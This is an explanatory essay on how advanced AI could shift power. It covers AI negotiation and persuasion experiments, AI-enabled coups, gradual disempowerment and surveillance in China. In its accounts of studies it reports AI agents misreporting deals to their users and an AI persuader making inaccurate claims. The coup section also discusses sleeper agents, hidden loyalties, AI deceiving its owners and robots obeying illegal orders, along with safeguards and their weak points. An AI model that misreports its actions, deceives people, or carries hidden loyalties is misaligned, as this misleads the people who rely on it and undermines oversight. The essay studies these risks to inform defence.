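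When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, it got 52.3 percent of the joint profit. When the models swapped roles, GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent as the buyer. The joint profit was about the same as when both sides used the same model, so the stronger model benefited mainly by getting a larger share.

When models from different companies bargained, a model's general ability did not determine its share of the joint profit. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model, kept only 27.3 percent when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9 percent when it sold to the other two companies' models. Liang and Xu think this limits the conclusions that can be drawn from Project Deal, which compared two models from a single company.

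Of the factors tested, patience had the largest effect on how the agents divided the profit. Both agents were told how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every round. In the unequal OpenAI pairs, the buyer's share ranged from about 67 percent when delay hurt the seller most to about 26 percent when it hurt the buyer most. The main experimental factors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in shares, so individual deals remained hard to predict. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation.

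This is compatible with the failure of aggressive instructions in Project Deal. Telling an agent to sound tough does not change what the other side loses by refusing, whereas in the supply-chain game both agents knew that one of them would lose more by waiting.

### Changing people's minds

Liberal politics relies on opponents settling disputes by argument, so a lead in persuasion could affect it more than a lead in bargaining. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The AI models came from four companies, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

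| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and some practice | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 5.9 |

The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, so the AI's lead over them was large. Many of them then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

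The AI wrote more and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while canvassers from a professional fundraising firm raised them by 6.6 pence.

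Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Anyone hoping to gain power by shaping what the public understands would probably need to reach people repeatedly, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

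### Bargaining skill and coercive power

In all these experiments the weaker side could say no. In Project Deal, an Opus agent had to find a price the other agent would accept, and if two agents failed to agree, both users kept what they had. Participants in the persuasion studies could leave after the second exchange.

Skill affects where a deal falls within the bargaining range, but force can change the range. Suppose the owner of the folding bike would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70. At either $38 or $65, both are better off than with no sale. If the buyer could take the bike with little risk, the owner would have reason to accept almost nothing for it.

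Weak agents sometimes accepted deals that were worse than no deal. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. In the price-haggling study by Zhu and colleagues, one small Qwen model exceeded its budget about 12 percent of the time. A person who authorizes such an agent to sign loses the protection of being able to refuse. The three companies' strongest models never agreed to a money-losing contract when negotiating with copies of themselves, and did so in only three of their 1,440 negotiations with one another. Such contracts may therefore become rare as better models get cheaper.

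It would be risky to assume that these gaps would be the same size in politics. Many of the items in Project Deal cost a few dollars, and the traders were colleagues, some of whom wanted to seem nice. Governments can bluff, spy and threaten. A lead in persuasion might also help someone gather force, since Kokotajlo's conquerors depended on winning allies, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Does an unnoticed disadvantage weaken consent?

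One can argue that a stronger AI's advantage does not make bargaining ineffective. Shoppers rarely know the lowest price a seller would have taken, and human negotiators also differ in skill. An owner who gets $38 for a broken bike may still prefer the money to the bike.

But consent also depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to. The employees had agreed to let an agent trade for them, without knowing that some colleagues would have a better one. If they had known, they might have asked for the same model, set higher minimum prices or stayed out, but people can't respond to a disadvantage they haven't noticed. The losses could also add up, since overpaying by $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year would cost $490.

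The unnoticed gap is therefore a good reason to doubt that people have accepted the market's rules, though not a strong reason to cancel a single sale. The persuasion results raise a more serious problem, because someone may sincerely agree with a policy on the basis of a claim they had no practical way to recognise as false, and their vote would then count as consent to it.

### Equal models and human approval

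Giving everyone the same model would remove the gap between Opus and Haiku but not differences in patience, so a large firm that could wait would still have an advantage over a supplier that needed cash this week. Equal access could also leave a lot of power with the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could decide which positions their models will argue for.

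Human supervision can help if people take an active part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with the same model on both sides. In some of them, one side also had a user, played by another AI model, who could advise the agent and had to approve the final deal. Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents with only written instructions. Agents whose user kept replying with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" earned no more.

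Requiring people to approve deals may therefore achieve little if they approve them without much thought. The gains were also largest in games about dividing money or setting one price, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss. People who have time to supervise an agent could gain another advantage over those who don't.

Approval also depends on what the agent tells its user. The simulated users could not see the messages between the two agents. In about 13 percent of negotiations, the user's agent misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative. Pan and colleagues found that this rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. If real users had the same experience, people using Haiku could get worse prices and worse information about those prices. Some other small models misreported much less often, so cheap agents need not have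 this flaw.

If users could see the offers, even a quick look would catch some mistakes, such as when an agent in Project Deal bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. Simple software could also block any deal that exceeded a budget or fell below cost. A bad price is harder to catch, because someone looking at an offer of $38 cannot tell that a better agent would have got $65.

### The three test questions

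The stronger agents got better terms at little extra cost, but they could not take anything without the other side's agreement.

They also needed cooperation after the deal. In Project Deal, the sellers had to bring their belongings to the office. The persuaders had no way to hold people to their new opinions, most of which drifted back within months.

The organisers' rules limited the agents to negotiation, which determined every price. Anthropic promised to carry out the deals in the real market, and the agents had no means of seizing goods. Outside an experiment, someone would have to enforce such rules against the stronger side.

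## A coup carried out with AI

Soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out a government's orders, just as the weaker side in the bargaining experiments could refuse a deal. This makes it hard for a small group to carry out a coup, an illegal seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make the cooperation of soldiers and officials unnecessary. No such coup has occurred, and the argument is based on past coups, early experiments and forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet.

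### Why coups have needed many people

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described two kinds of coup to the host, Filan. In a military coup, officers suddenly take over the government by force. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Executive coups are rare in mature democracies, but Davidson thinks they are a more realistic danger there than military ones.

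In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats military coups as coordination problems. According to Davidson's summary, Singh thinks most soldiers want to avoid fighting their comrades, so each tries to be on the winning side. That will be whichever side the other soldiers support, and nobody can be sure which it is. Soldiers who hate the government will still defend it if they expect everyone else to do so. Soldiers may accept a new ruler most of them dislike if they think the army already supports him.

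Coup plotters try to make their success look certain. The classic method is to capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the old government has fallen. If nobody contradicts the announcement, more people believe it. A tenth of an army would lose a battle against the other nine tenths, but it may never have to fight one if the rest are unsure of each other.

Conscience makes this harder for the plotters. Suppose an officer loses 10 if she ends up on the losing side, and joining the coup troubles her conscience, which adds a loss of 2. If she thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, her expected loss is 10q if she sides with the government and 10(1 − q) + 2 if she joins the coup, so she joins once q is above 0.6. If the loss from her conscience is 8, she joins only when q is above 0.9. If it is more than 10, she refuses even when the coup is certain to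 succeed. Officers who refuse also make the coup less likely to succeed, which gives others a reason to stay loyal. Davidson thinks American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect the same of one another.

Civilian officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped force Nixon to resign the following August.

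Plotters who succeed still have to govern. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because people throughout society were dissatisfied.

### Secrecy and the size of a plot

Many plotters also need to keep their plans secret, which gets harder as more people learn of them. If each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of participants. That is about 0.004 percent with 1,000 participants, 50 percent with 69, and 82 percent with 20. Replacing most of the participants with obedient machines could turn a plot that would almost certainly be exposed into one that would probably stay secret.

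But people's decisions to expose a plot are rarely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that all participants are fanatics who would never talk, and an even chance that each has a 2 percent chance of talking. The average chance of a participant talking is still 1 percent, yet a plot with 1,000 participants now has about a 50 percent chance of staying secret. Refusals can also spread, as when one officer's protest encourages others to speak up.

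Copies of a single AI model tend to behave alike. If the model is willing to help with a coup plot, a thousand copies may add hardly any risk of exposure, but even one copy could expose the plot if the developer has trained the model to report such requests to an outside authority.

The example also leaves out what happens in public. An executive coup can unfold openly, with lawyers defending each step, and voters, courts or crowds can still defeat it. Secrecy also does not help a new ruler collect taxes or keep hospitals running.

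### How AI could replace human cooperation

Forethought has in mind AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and it would control robots that could replace soldiers. Heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI companies would be best placed to misuse it.

The most direct danger is a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to one leader. In one hypothetical scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival country. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't make clear which comes first, so they sometimes obey illegal orders.

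A leader who is not planning a coup might still want obedient AI systems because they are convenient. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for obedience. Davidson told Filan that the American Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but he was not confident that its wording would rule out a robot army loyal to the president.

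Davidson thinks a coup might need only 10 percent of the robots to be loyal to its leaders if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In Singh's account, human soldiers stand aside because they don't know what their comrades will do. Robots might stand aside because their designers had told them to, in the hope of keeping them out of politics.

Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped him.

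An AI system might instead have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until a certain moment, although in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Forethought worries most about the head of a leading AI company who has replaced most of the staff with AI. One compromised system could help build the next, and the loyalty might eventually reach systems the army uses.

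Davidson sees serious obstacles to this. A company would worry that better tests might reveal the hidden loyalty years later. An army would use hundreds of different AI systems, which would be hard to control from one place, and its contractors would check the designs. Filan added that an executive whose AI could deceive everyone else should worry that it was deceiving him too. Davidson replied that the executive might have much better tests than outsiders, but agreed that a company with doubts about its AI's real goals might hesitate to push it into the army.

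Getting AI to do what its owner wants, which researchers call alignment, would not prevent a coup, because a coup leader needs an AI that obeys him. If he wrongly believed the AI was obedient, he might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

Exclusive access to much better AI could help a small group seize power even if the government and army used little AI. The group would have better political advice than its opponents, and it could do secret research without employing people who might report it. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed one version of Claude between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A delay like that would matter much more if AI could do all AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of AI progress in four months.

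So far, however, the number of developers has grown. In a database that Forethought cites, the models that cost the most to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty after that. The report still expects rising costs and faster progress to reduce the number of leading developers. That number matters because exclusive access would be hard to keep with several rivals close behind.

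Arms manufacturers already make weapons powerful enough for a coup, but Davidson knew of no manufacturer that had used its weapons to stage one. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a single AI company might end up supplying the systems that design and run all these weapons.

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10 percent but called the number "very made up". He imagined perhaps two uncertain steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which would give 16 percent, and he wondered whether his estimate should be higher. He did not say by when a coup might happen. The figure is too rough to be a measurement, but it indicates how seriously he takes the danger.

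### Hacking and obedience in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking, and let selected organisations use it to protect their systems. Some commentators argued that similar abilities would soon spread to other companies and eventually to models that anyone can download. A smaller group with less expertise could then disrupt important computer systems during a political crisis. On this view, a coup might not require overwhelming force or an AI able to run a country.

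The argument is much stronger for disruption than for taking power. Disrupted communications could make it harder for a government to show that it was still in control, which matters in Singh's account. But the attackers would still have no army, and nobody would have to take orders from them. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses if they get access early enough. Restricting access gives them time to do this, but it lets a private company decide who gets protection.

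In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson said that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that officials would probably question and delay a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance. But a developer could program AI for "complete obedience", he said. Davidson expected that leaders who want efficiency will be tempted to replace officials with AI, and he saw an early version of this thinking in DOGE, Elon Musk's effort to make the American government more efficient.

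He also worried that democracies would be too slow. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50 percent, and thought political crises might then unfold ten times faster. He called it extremely dangerous to respond by letting a trusted leader make quick decisions, and preferred to use AI to speed up democratic institutions. For example, AI systems representing Britain and Germany might negotiate an arms agreement in a day and leave the final decision to human leaders. But the leaders' approval might not mean much if they were as uninvolved as the passive users in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

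### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that companies and governments put many safeguards in place before AI can seriously help with a coup. The main ones fall into five groups.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on legitimate use | Keep officials from using government AI for party advantage, and keep any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup | Leaders may change or ignore the rules |
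| Audits for hidden loyalties | Let independent experts examine a model, its training data and its code | The developer may know far more than the auditors |
| Several suppliers | Let one company's AI check another's | The suppliers may all depend on the same underlying model |
| Shared access | Give legislators, auditors and other parties abilities similar to those of the leaders | Some abilities are dangerous if they spread |
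| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Replace some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide | The law is often unclear |

Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. Suppose each company has a 5 percent chance of supplying a model with a hidden loyalty, and a coup requires the same person to have compromised both models. The chance of that is at most 0.25 percent if the two risks are independent, but it could be close to 5 percent if both companies built their models with help from the same compromised AI.

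Audits would need better science. Davidson said that most researchers in this area study AI systems that develop the wrong goals by accident, and that very few study loyalties that someone has deliberately hidden. He also suggested that companies store copies of their models in a secure place, so that a plotter could not destroy the evidence before someone invented a better test.

How widely to share access to an AI ability depends on the ability. Forethought would make most strategic advice widely available because it is useful to nearly everyone. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It would not share military abilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them.

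An AI that refuses unlawful orders is the closest substitute for a conscientious soldier, but it would have to decide what the law requires, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may disagree about that. If every machine deferred to the highest court, the judges could stage a coup themselves, whereas human soldiers would be unlikely to support judges who suddenly claimed the right to run the country. Davidson tentatively suggests that the AI predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This approach would not stop a leader who changed the law first, as leaders often do in an executive coup, because the machines would then enforce the new law.

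Obeying the law too strictly could also be a mistake. Filan pointed out that the United States began by illegally breaking away from Britain, and said it is probably good that such things are sometimes possible. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Human armies don't have to settle in advance what they will do if part of the country tries to leave, but anyone who designs an automated army has to build in some answer, perhaps without realising it.

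### Would the safeguards hold?

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks that no one person could remove some of them, such as legislative oversight. Others would be harder to remove if they imposed little burden and many people understood the reasons for them. Leaders might also never seriously consider seizing power without an easy opportunity. Some might even want clear rules against personally loyal AI, to keep a later leader from becoming a tyrant. As a precedent for such restraint, Forethought cites the long period when most American presidents chose not to seek a third term, although no law stopped them.

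The custom that presidents serve no more than two terms lasted until Franklin Roosevelt broke it in 1940, which shows that voluntary restraint can survive for a long time but that one popular leader can end it. A president whose party controlled the legislature could probably remove most of the proposed rules. Removing them would at least serve as a warning, because people would have reason to ask why he wanted to do it. The warning would be useful only while soldiers and officials could still act on it.

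Another objection is that the defenders of a democracy would have AI too. This is a good answer to a plot that depends on exclusive access to AI, provided the defenders' systems are nearly as good, but a weaker one to an army of loyal robots. Davidson told Filan that the opposition's AI could analyse the situation and recommend what to do, but would have no legal authority over the government's robots and no way to install itself on them. Better advice would help mainly if people who could act on it still worked inside the government.

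Fear of a coup can become a reason to concentrate power. A president who worries about an AI company might put his own allies in charge of it, and a company that worries about the president might hide its best systems from him. Both could sincerely believe they were protecting democracy. A similar problem arises if an employee secretly alters a model so that it would refuse to help with a coup. Davidson was nervous about this idea because it resembles inserting a hidden loyalty, and he thought both should be taboo.

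A single national AI project would raise the same problem on a larger scale. It might be easier to protect from foreign spies and might reduce the pressure to race. But everyone would depend on one supplier, and no outside experts would know enough to check its work. Davidson thought a very carefully designed project could still be safer than the situation in 2025, when he saw few limits on AI companies or on what a president could demand from them. But he preferred several regulated companies. By 2026 he supported transparency more firmly than any other remedy. He told Gultasli that AI companies should disclose much more about how they train and test their systems, partly because regulators who know too little might do harm.

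Transparency avoids some of the dangers of other remedies because it gives nobody new powers of command. But publishing the details of military or hacking systems could help criminals and foreign enemies, so some information would have to go only to trusted people. Among them, Forethought would include legislators from all major parties, auditors and many of the company's own employees, so that no single group could decide what the others learned.

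### The three test questions

A small group could take power without unacceptable losses only if most of the armed forces obeyed it or did not intervene. Human soldiers in a mature democracy would probably refuse to help, but an automated army would do what its designers and commanders had set it up to do.

The group could keep and use that power without wider cooperation only if machines could also do the work of officials, police and much of the workforce. A coup might therefore succeed years before its leaders could govern alone, and in the meantime they would face the same kind of pressure as the officers in Ghana.

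Institutional limits would have the best chance of changing the outcome of a coup while the government still relied on people who could refuse orders. Once machines had replaced them, the limits would work only if someone had already built them into the machines or kept some of the machines under separate control. Negotiation could still matter if the plotters needed other commanders to stand aside, since each commander could ask for something in return.

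## Citizens' leverage when rulers need them less

Citizens could lose their influence within days in a coup, or over decades while elections continue on schedule. The argument for the slow loss is that rulers grant rights and services because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or because they fear a revolt. Automation could remove that need, and surveillance could reduce that fear. China's digital surveillance provides some evidence about fear of revolt, and oil states show how governments behave when they need few taxpayers. Nobody has automated a whole economy or police force, so claims about the effects of doing so are projections.

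### What a selfish ruler gains from public services

Suppose a ruler cares only about money and staying in power, and spends $1,000 a year per citizen on schools and clinics. Because they are healthier and better educated, citizens each pay an extra $1,500 a year in tax. The spending also lowers the yearly chance of a revolt by two percentage points. A revolt would cost the ruler the equivalent of $50,000 per citizen, so the added safety is worth another $1,000, bringing the ruler's total return to $2,500 for every $1,000 spent.

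If machines take over most of the work and the extra tax falls to $300, the spending still brings in $1,300. If surveillance makes revolts so difficult that schools and clinics lower the risk by only 0.2 points, the spending brings in $1,600. But if both happen, it brings in $400, and the ruler stops paying.

Governments today are far from that point. Over 70 percent of the British government's income comes directly from taxes on the population, according to BlueDot's *Gradual disempowerment summary*. Drago and Laine (2025) report in *The Intelligence Curse* that corporate taxes averaged only 11.5 percent of revenue across the mostly rich countries of the OECD in 2022. They suggest watching whether governments start to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as some now depend on oil.

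### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because societies need human labour and thought to function. Clerks use their judgement when they apply rules, and even a dictator has to keep his police reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, but that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

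Citizens could lose their leverage without anyone plotting against them. A ministry might replace its clerks with AI because AI is cheaper and takes no bribes, and an army might automate because its rivals have. Crime might fall and services improve. But legislators would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Citizens who wanted to challenge a decision might need more AI to understand it. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and absolute disempowerment when people struggle to afford necessities because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

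Drago and Laine start from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little from educating its people. Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments and companies in the same way, and call this the intelligence curse. They think it could be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and people still have to manage it. They accept that many parents will always want human teachers, but doubt that anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

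The two accounts differ on who would be left in charge. Drago and Laine mostly describe human rulers and owners who no longer need anyone else, much like the states in Drexler's argument that could discard their people. Kulveit and colleagues think presidents and chief executives could lose control too, and that humanity might die out. They also worry more about culture, because AI companions and AI-made media could change what people want from politics.

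Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent citizens from losing their leverage. Drago and Laine are more hopeful in The Intelligence Curse. They warn that institutional reforms alone would not be stable, so they also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Automation could instead cause a financial crisis or mass unrest long before it was complete, while companies still needed workers and customers and governments still needed human police. People would then have a chance to bargain, but only until the next wave of automation.

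### Surveillance and public spending in China

Dictators struggle to find out who opposes them because people hide opinions that could get them arrested. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that this ignorance benefits the public, because a government that cannot identify its most determined opponents has to keep everyone else satisfied so that few people will join a protest.

Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, 50 of whom would organise protests. Providing all 1,000 with public services, which would keep the other 950 at home, costs 10 per person, or 10,000 in all. Detaining someone costs 40. If one in ten of the people police detain is an organiser, they have to detain 500 people to stop all 50, at a cost of 20,000, so services are cheaper. If surveillance raises the proportion to one in two, they need to detain only 100 people, at a cost of 4,000.

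Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them from travelling. The second phase added street cameras.

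For the first phase, Xu used the budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed their surveillance systems by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. For example, if police spending had grown by 30 percent in the early group and 20 percent in the late one, Xu would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to surveillance. This is correct only if spending would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

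For the second phase, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, compiled by a commission of the US Congress. Around 660 counties received the new camera systems in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. He could therefore compare arrests before and after each wave with arrests in counties that had no system yet.

In both phases the results matched the theory. Surveillance increased police spending and the number of political prisoners, and it reduced spending on welfare, farming and other public goods. Xu obtained similar results after allowing for the possibility that places with more repression adopted surveillance earlier.

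The evidence has several weaknesses. Police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. The list of prisoners is incomplete and contains only about 1.5 detentions per county over twelve years. The spending data end two years after the first phase. Xu also identified the early prefectures by awards their police had received for completing the project well, and unusually capable police might have changed local spending even without the project.

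The study suggests that Chinese people under more surveillance received less than they otherwise would have, but not necessarily less than before. The fall in spending was relative to other counties, and China abolished its tax on farming in 2006 and was expanding rural health insurance at the time.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what happened when local police in China bought facial recognition. They matched news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

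It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology and may stay restless. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition technology. Systems bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so general wealth or technical skill probably does not explain the result.

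Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and more of the officers they employed worked at desks. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, including some for commercial customers. It was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Government spending driven by fear of protest can therefore help fund better tools for preventing it.

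Beraja and colleagues caution that AI is not the main source of China's political stability. Only about a quarter of the episodes they count as unrest were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as calls for policy change or boycotts. Less public unrest might mean that people were as unhappy as before but afraid to show it.

In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance discourages political participation and can expand without much resistance because people barely notice it. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) describes two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. The experiments covered four kinds of digital control, the least intrusive being cameras in public places, and some participants were told that the government used surveillance for political control. Participants weighed the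 benefits of surveillance against the risks they knew about. Surveillance may therefore spread more easily when the government keeps quiet about its political purpose.

*Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, also by Chen and Zhan, argues that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. None of these studies shows what a government could do with today's AI models, which can read and summarise millions of private messages.

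In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite surveillance cameras. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, though it also had other reasons to do so, including a weak economy and infections it could no longer contain. Surveillance had not made protest impossible, and it still required many people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe China's surveillance system as a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations.

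### Did soldiers and workers win the vote?

The argument about lost leverage assumes that people gained rights because rulers needed them. Britain at the end of the First World War fits this well. A 1918 law gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. It took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But it gave the vote only to some women over 30, which left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

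Other researchers emphasise the fear of revolution. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that a crowd could force European elites to promise higher wages or poor relief, but the elites could break the promise once the crowd had gone home. Giving workers the vote solved this problem because it let them influence taxes in quieter years too. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. In his 2009 worldwide history of voting rights, Adam Przeworski concluded that threats of unrest better explain how poorer men got the vote than how women did, since parties often supported women's suffrage in the hope of winning women's votes.

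Rulers have often depended on people without giving them much political power. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814, but from 1849 until 1918 its voting system gave the richest taxpayers, about 5 percent of voters, as much weight as the poorest four fifths. Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states prevented most of their Black residents from voting. The Soviet Union depended on a mass army and millions of factory workers, but did not allow free elections. Conversely, India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, although most of its people were farmers and it had a volunteer army.

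Public services do not always reflect citizens' strength either. In a 2022 study, Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts, to teach children obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite this study when they argue that governments built schools because they depended on their people.

Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France phased out conscription around 2000, and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took the vote away from people they no longer needed as soldiers. But they all still needed workers and taxpayers, so full automation would be a much harder test of whether rights last.

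The historical premise that citizens have leverage when rulers need them is only partly right. People can withhold their labour or military service, but only if they can organise and the ruler cannot easily force them to work or fight. Parties competing for votes can also extend rights to people with little other leverage.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are a closer comparison for a government that does not need its citizens' taxes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 but were still at 109.

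Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s, which gave them good reason to buy public support. Drago and Laine doubt that the possibility of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect threats early and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who had granted services out of fear could also withdraw them once the danger passed.

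Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it discovered oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not. This supports the view that strong institutions can protect people from the resource curse.

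Norway's government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs people to do almost every kind of work. Alaska comes closer to governing without taxing its citizens. It abolished its state income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court later upheld the cut. In 2018 a candidate who promised much larger dividends won the governorship, but the legislature refused to pay the full amount. Alaskans kept political influence without paying state income tax, but federal law also protected them.

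The Gulf monarchies show that rulers' need for labour does not always give workers leverage. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they cannot vote and the government can deport them. Citizens, a small minority, receive generous services.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found no such effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s, after governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the income. By analogy, governments that taxed AI companies lightly might not become rentier states, which live mainly on resource income, but the companies could become very powerful.

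### Can votes, organisation or ownership replace lost leverage?

Voters who lose their jobs still have the legal power to tax AI companies and share out the money. Supporting everyone could also become much cheaper relative to national output. If AI raised a country's output per person from $80,000 to $800,000, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take 5 percent of output instead of half. A little electoral pressure, or even a little kindness, might then be enough to secure the payments.

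Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural limit, so a government might refuse even 5 percent if it feared falling behind a rival. Another problem, raised by Kulveit and colleagues, is that the state gains leverage over people who depend on it for income. An official who can stop someone's payments has a powerful way to discourage criticism, even if that person can still vote.

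Automated enforcement makes this more dangerous for the same reason it makes coups easier. If the machines obeyed only the president, voters would keep their legal authority but have no way to enforce it. Machines that followed the courts, however, might enforce a ruling against a president more reliably than frightened officers would.

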